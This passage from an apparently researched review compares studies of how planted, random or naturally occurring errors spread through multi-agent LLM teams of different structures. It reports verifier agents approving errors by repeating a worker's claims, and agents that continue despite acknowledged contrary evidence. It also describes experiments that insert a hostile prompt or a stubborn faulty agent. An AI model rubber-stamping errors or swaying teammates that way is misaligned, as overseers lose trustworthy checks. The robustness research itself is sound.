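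A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The score penalises claims that have no close match in a list of reference facts, so an agent can lower it by leaving out true details. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains with planted errors but report no results for them, so the two kinds of error can't be compared directly. Their study is too weak to establish that natural errors fade in chains.

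### Which findings the real failures support

The failures that Wang and colleagues traced most resemble those in the experiments on reviewers. In 19 of Wang's cases, an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence and continued anyway. Similarly, some of Ghafouri's judges noted that a planted value contradicted the patient's record but still approved the run. TeamBench's Verifiers also approved errors that no one had planted, by repeating the worker's claims. This failure to stop errors evidently does not come from the way researchers plant them.

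The real failures also give some support to two other findings. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted task, so all the experts worked from the same false input. This is a naturally occurring counterpart of the shared error in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, but there was no matching run in which only one expert received the wrong task. The false beliefs that persisted after a new plan resemble those of the misinformed agents in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, most of which kept their wrong answers without being told to defend them.

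The rankings of chains, stars and fully connected teams remain untested on errors that arise by themselves. Kim and colleagues varied the architecture but did not follow individual errors through it, and the systems in the 95 failures differed in their agents and tasks as well as in how the agents were linked. The greater influence of a faulty hub and the effect of an error's timing are also untested. The early origins of the real failures don't show that early errors do more harm, because the researchers deliberately recorded the first fault and looked only at runs that failed.

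A direct test could take errors that agents made by themselves and replay them in teams that differ only in how their agents are linked, with a baseline run for each. If the teammates ran on the same model that made the error and worked on the same task, the test would preserve the error's plausibility, the task's difficulty and any weakness the agents share.

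## Why the experiments rank the structures differently

Experiments on team structure differ in where they place the error and whose answer counts, which explains much of their disagreement. The table compares eight of them. The only one not yet discussed is *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave every agent the same chance of producing a random answer in each round and then trained a model to design networks that withstand such failures.

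| Study | Structures | Place of the fault | Task | Answer rule | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | chain, fully connected, hierarchical | agent that does the main work | code, mathematics, translation, text evaluation | tester, judge or other final agent | points lost | hierarchical | chain |
| *NetSafe* | chain, ring, tree, star, fully connected | end of chain, root, hub, any member | facts, common sense, arithmetic | none | normal agents' accuracy after ten rounds | chain; fully connected on arithmetic | star; tree on arithmetic |
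| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* | star, fully connected | hub, leaf, any member | common sense, choice of tool | none | normal agents' right answers turned wrong | star with faulty leaf | star with faulty hub |
| Chataigner and colleagues | fully connected, mesh, star, chain, cycle | every position before the final answer | judging people from profiles | vote, hub or last agent | decisions changed | fully connected, mesh | chain, cycle |
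| Shen and colleagues | fully connected, thinned out to a chain | each agent in turn | general knowledge | one team answer | right team answers turned wrong, weighted | chain | fully connected |
| *From Local Errors to System Failures* | six workflows | one agent, or the shared input | questions that need several facts | differs by workflow | accuracy lost | feedback loop | mesh |
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | chain, chain with bypass, hierarchy | a message at one of three points | web, software and office tasks | deciding agent | tasks completed | chain with bypass | hierarchy, just behind the chain |
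| *ResMAS* | networks of 10 to 20 agents | any agent, at random, in every round | mathematics, exam questions, chess | majority vote | accuracy kept as failures increase | more links | fewer links |

(For *From Local Errors to System Failures*, the entries are the two workflows that the paper contrasts, with the error in the shared input.)

Hierarchical teams rank first in one row and last in another, and chains rank both first and last several times. The star is both the best and the worst case in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, because the outcome depends on whether the faulty agent is a leaf or the hub.

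REPA, the prediction model in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, represents the effect of an error as a product of three matrices, G = CTB. B describes where the error enters, T how the linked agents pass it on, and C which agent's output counts as the result. An experiment measures only the product, so two experiments on identical teams can produce different rankings if they differ in B or C.

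### A toy model of five agents

Small invented examples are enough to reverse a ranking. They rest on these assumptions:

- The team answers a yes-or-no question, and exactly one agent is faulty and always wrong.
- A normal agent that receives no wrong answer is right.
- In a chain, a normal agent that receives a wrong answer adopts it half the time. Otherwise it gives the right answer, and the agents after it are right too.
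- In a star with a wrong hub, each of the four leaves adopts the error half the time, independently of the others.
- In a fully connected team, each normal agent adopts the error one time in ten, because it also reads three right answers.

If the first agent in the chain is wrong, the next four are wrong with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The last agent is therefore wrong about 6% of the time, and the normal agents are wrong 23% of the time on average. If the fourth agent is wrong instead, it can mislead only the fifth. The last agent is then wrong 50% of the time, but the normal agents' average falls to 12.5%.

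The table adds the other two teams and a majority vote that includes the faulty agent:

| Team | Normal agents wrong, on average | One normal agent's answer wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, first agent faulty | 23% | 6% (the last) | 25% |
| Chain, fourth agent faulty | 12.5% | 50% (the last) | 0% |
| Star, hub faulty | 50% | 50% (any leaf) | 69% |
| Fully connected | 10% | 10% (any normal agent) | 5% |

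A chain whose first agent is faulty looks safer than the fully connected team if only one agent's answer counts (6% against 10%), but more dangerous if all the normal agents' answers count (23% against 10%). Moving the faulty agent from first to fourth in the chain makes the result much worse or much better, depending on which answers count. In the star, the hub usually decides for the team, and when it does, a faulty hub makes the team's answer wrong every time.

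The percentages are illustrative, and the difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the adoption rates. If agents in the fully connected team also adopted the error half the time, their vote would be wrong 69% of the time too. A vote is wrong less often than a single normal agent only if the normal agents adopt the error less than about 23% of the time. Above that rate, the faulty agent's vote tips too many close votes toward the error.

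### Where the error starts

In this model, the risk in a chain depends on which agent is faulty. The last agent's answer is wrong 6% of the time if the first agent is faulty, 12.5% if the second is, 25% if the third, 50% if the fourth, and 100% if the last. If each agent is equally likely to be the faulty one, the average is 39%.

In the real experiments, the faulty agent's position suited some structures better than others. *NetSafe*, for example, put it at the end of the chain but at the hub of the star. Chataigner and colleagues also tested it just before the agent that decides, which is usually the most damaging place in a chain.

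*When Messages Go Wrong* gives the clearest example of a ranking that holds only when the fault is in one position. When a request or a tool's result disappeared, the chain with a bypass and the two other workflows differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The bypass raised the success rate by about 66 points when the worker's evidence disappeared and by about 42 when it was altered. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how many of the injected faults affect the one message that the bypass duplicates.

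### How long the error lasts

Some experimenters replaced a single response, while others kept an agent wrong for ten rounds. To see how much this matters, suppose again that a normal agent in a fully connected team adopts the error with a probability of 10% in each round in which the faulty agent repeats it. To keep the arithmetic simple, agents that have been misled don't mislead others. These are the shares of normal agents that are wrong after ten rounds of discussion:

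| | Error in the first round only | Error in all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misled agents never recover | 10% | 65% |
| Misled agents recover with a probability of 40% per round | 0.1% | 20% |

More discussion corrects a temporary error if agents can change their minds back, but it also gives an agent that stays faulty more chances to persuade the others. Chataigner and colleagues tested temporary errors, and their densely connected teams, which kept talking after the error, did well.

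Stopping the discussion earlier can also change the order. On the common-sense questions in *NetSafe*, the ring was narrowly ahead and the tree last after three rounds, but after ten rounds the chain was first and the star last. On arithmetic, the fully connected team led both times, but the chain was last after three rounds and the tree after ten. On simple facts, the chain stayed first and the star last, but the gap between them grew from 2.5 points in the second round to 17.4 in the tenth. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, so these changes in rank mean less than the widening gap on facts.

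### Divided work and repeated work

The word "chain" covers two different arrangements. In MetaGPT and in the workflows of *When Messages Go Wrong*, each agent does a different part of the job, so an error in one part can spoil the whole result unless it is caught. In *Corrupting Ties*, every agent in the chain could do the whole job alone.

In the earlier example, three agents each make an independent mistake 10% of the time. They fail 27% of the time if they divide a task into three necessary parts, but 2.8% of the time if each does the whole task and they vote on a yes-or-no answer. If one agent is made faulty, the voting team is wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, which is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. The team that divides the work always fails unless another agent repairs the faulty part. Comparing a chain that divides work with a fully connected team that repeats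 it therefore measures the effect of redundancy as well as that of the links between agents.

This helps to explain why hierarchies did well in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, who attribute the result to a judge that sees several versions of the same work. The hierarchy in *When Messages Go Wrong* has a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor has no second version to compare. That team did no better than the plain chain.

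Repeated work also helps less if the agents read each other's work before they answer. Only the first agent answers alone in Shen and colleagues' fully connected team, whereas all five do in Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected team. This difference is a likely reason the two studies reach opposite conclusions.

Two other results support this. In *Corrupting Ties*, replacing an agent's second answer in a fully connected team changed its next decision less often than replacing its first. When the second answer was replaced, the agent still had its original, independent answer in its history. In the accuracy tests by Shen and colleagues, a fully connected team averaged 82.2% and LLM-Debate 87.5%. In the original debate method, all agents also read one another, but only after each has answered alone. The prompts may differ too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the schedule.

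### Links carry corrections as well as errors

In a team whose agents are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, 16 of every 100 links run from a wrong agent to a right one (0.2 × 0.8) and could spread an error. Another 16 run from a right agent to a wrong one and could spread a correction. Adding links helps if agents accept a larger share of the corrections than of the errors, such as 60% against 30%, and hurts if they accept more errors than corrections. A faulty agent makes added links more likely to hurt because none of its own links ever carries a correction.

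Shen and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. They planted wrong answers, and they also took 500 questions that their team of six GPT-3.5 agents had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. Their score for the spread of corrections was 10.5% higher in the fully connected team than in the chain, while their score for the spread of errors was up to 19% lower in the chain. With no planted answers, accuracy was highest at medium density.

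Both percentages understate the effect of links because the score divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. In a fully connected team of six, every agent has five links and a weight of 1/√5 = 0.45. In a chain, the two end agents have a weight of 1 and the four others 1/√2 = 0.71, so the average weight is 0.80. Without this weighting, and assuming that all positions in the chain have a similar effect, one planted error changed the fully connected team's answer about 2.2 times as often as the chain's. For one planted correction, the factor was about 2.0, so the extra links amplified errors and corrections by nearly the same amount.

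The best density then depends on which of the two the team needs more. A test that uses only questions the team would otherwise answer correctly can't show the benefit of corrections. Many faulty-agent experiments come close to this, because they use tasks their agents mostly solve or count only answers that were right in the baseline run.

### A network for each question

Shen and colleagues used these results to build EIB-Learner, which chooses the links separately for each question. It works as follows:

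1. Two graph neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers along the links of a network, read the question and the agents' roles. One of them works on a chain and the other on a fully connected team.
2. Each produces a score for every possible link.
3. A small additional network reads the question and decides how much weight to give each set of scores.
4. The combined scores serve as probabilities, and the program draws the actual links at random from them.

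Training needs only 40 or 60 questions. The program tries out networks and learns to prefer those that lead to right answers. With GPT-4o agents and no planted errors, the average accuracies over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding were:

| Design | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.8% |
| Fully connected | 82.2% |
| Tree | 83.4% |
| Chain | 84.5% |
| Random links | 85.3% |
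| LLM-Debate | 87.5% |
| G-Designer, an earlier learned design | 90.0% |
| EIB-Learner | 91.4% |

The learned designs beat all the fixed ones, although EIB-Learner's lead over G-Designer is only 1.3 points. On three of the tests, removing the part of EIB-Learner based on the fully connected team lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing the part based on the chain lowered it by 1.8 points. When nobody has planted an error, spreading good answers seems to matter more than containing bad ones.

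They then inserted a hostile prompt into one agent. Simple designs such as the chain and the tree lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy, while EIB-Learner lost 1.24%. The chain's poor result is hard to reconcile with the same paper's earlier finding that chains resist errors best, but the setup differed between the two tests in several ways. The agents now ran on GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5, and the measure was plain accuracy instead of a weighted count of changed answers.

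### Networks for random failures

In *ResMAS*, agents answer alone and then revise twice after reading their neighbours, and the majority decides. In each round, every agent has the same probability p of producing a random answer. The researchers measure accuracy F(p) at six values of p and calculate resilience as

R = 0.2 × [(F(0) + F(1)) / 2 + F(0.2) + F(0.4) + F(0.6) + F(0.8)] / F(0)

This approximates the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the team's accuracy without failures. A team that lost nothing would score 1. The division can favour a weak team. Take two invented teams with these accuracies:

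| Team | p = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 75% | 60% | 35% | 10% | 0.74 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 30% | 10% | 0.82 |

Team A is at least as accurate at every failure rate, but team B has the higher resilience because it had less to lose.

The researchers first tested 30 random networks on chess questions and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links. Shen and colleagues found nearly the opposite, plausibly because the type of fault differed. Random wrong answers rarely agree, so a majority vote easily filters them out. If a question has ten options, for example, two random wrong answers match only one time in nine. But an agent that keeps defending one false answer wins votes for that answer.

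To find good networks, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to list the links between agents when given a task, a number of agents and a maximum number of links. Testing one network of ten agents on mathematics can take hours, so they trained another program to predict whether a team would answer a question correctly at each failure rate. The program was right 86% of the time, and the language model then learned by trial and error from these predictions. A separate step rewrites each agent's prompt using cases in which a neighbour corrected or misled that agent.

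The averages below cover the three tasks. The random networks had prompts from OPRO, an existing method that gives every agent the same optimised prompt:

| Agents | Random network: 1, 2 or 3 links per agent | Learned network and prompts: 1, 2 or 3 links per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81, 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.78, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.84, 0.84 |

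*ResMAS* had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, team size and number of links. Its lead over the best competing method averaged about 0.03 and ranged from 0.002 to 0.09. Tripling the number of links raised its resilience by at most 0.02, while doubling the number of agents raised it by about 0.03 to 0.04. The training isn't evidence that more links are better, because the reward includes a bonus for using as many of the permitted links as possible. Dropping half the links lowers the reward by 0.5 points, far more than the differences in resilience between these networks.

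The agents' prompts may matter more than the links between them. On mathematics, with ten agents and ten links, a random network with an optimised prompt scored 0.785, while G-Designer's learned network, whose agents kept their original prompts, scored 0.490. On the chess questions, the learned network scored higher, with 0.707 against 0.661.

### Learned designs on new tasks and new faults

The researchers tested *ResMAS* on HumanEval, which the network designer had not been trained on, and on agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. *ResMAS* again beat the other network-design methods. The researchers reused the designer without retraining it but re-optimised the prompts for each task and model, so the result doesn't show that a finished team can move to a new task unchanged. In all these tests, the faults were random answers.

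The two learned designs also follow different principles. EIB-Learner aims to give many links to agents predicted to be accurate and few to those predicted to be wrong. This helps if the predictions are right, but a faulty agent that looks reliable would be linked to many others. *ResMAS* shows an example network in which all ten agents have the same number of links. Since that network is connected and has only ten links, it must be a ring. An even distribution makes sense when every agent is equally likely to fail.

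A ring did badly in *Corrupting Ties*, which calls it a cycle. The agents in that paper answer one after another and a single agent decides, whereas those in *ResMAS* all answer alone first and then vote, a difference that a diagram of the links doesn't show.

The Friedkin-Johnsen equation gives a rough idea of how an even network might cope with a stubborn agent. Take ten agents with a long-run susceptibility ψ of 0.5 and equal attention to all neighbours, and let one agent insist on a false answer that the others initially rule out. These are the normal agents' average final beliefs in the false answer:

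| Network | Faulty agent in the worst position | Faulty agent in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 11% | 11% |
| Fully connected | 10% | 10% |
| Star | 50% (hub) | 9% |

If the faulty agent's position is random, the three networks are almost equally safe on average. The even networks have an advantage only when an attacker can choose the position, or when the hub is more likely to fail than the other agents. The calculation ignores voting and assumes that agents weigh their neighbours equally, which real agents often don't. Neither *ResMAS* nor EIB-Learner has been tested on the harder case, where the team encounters a different kind of fault from the one the designer trained on.
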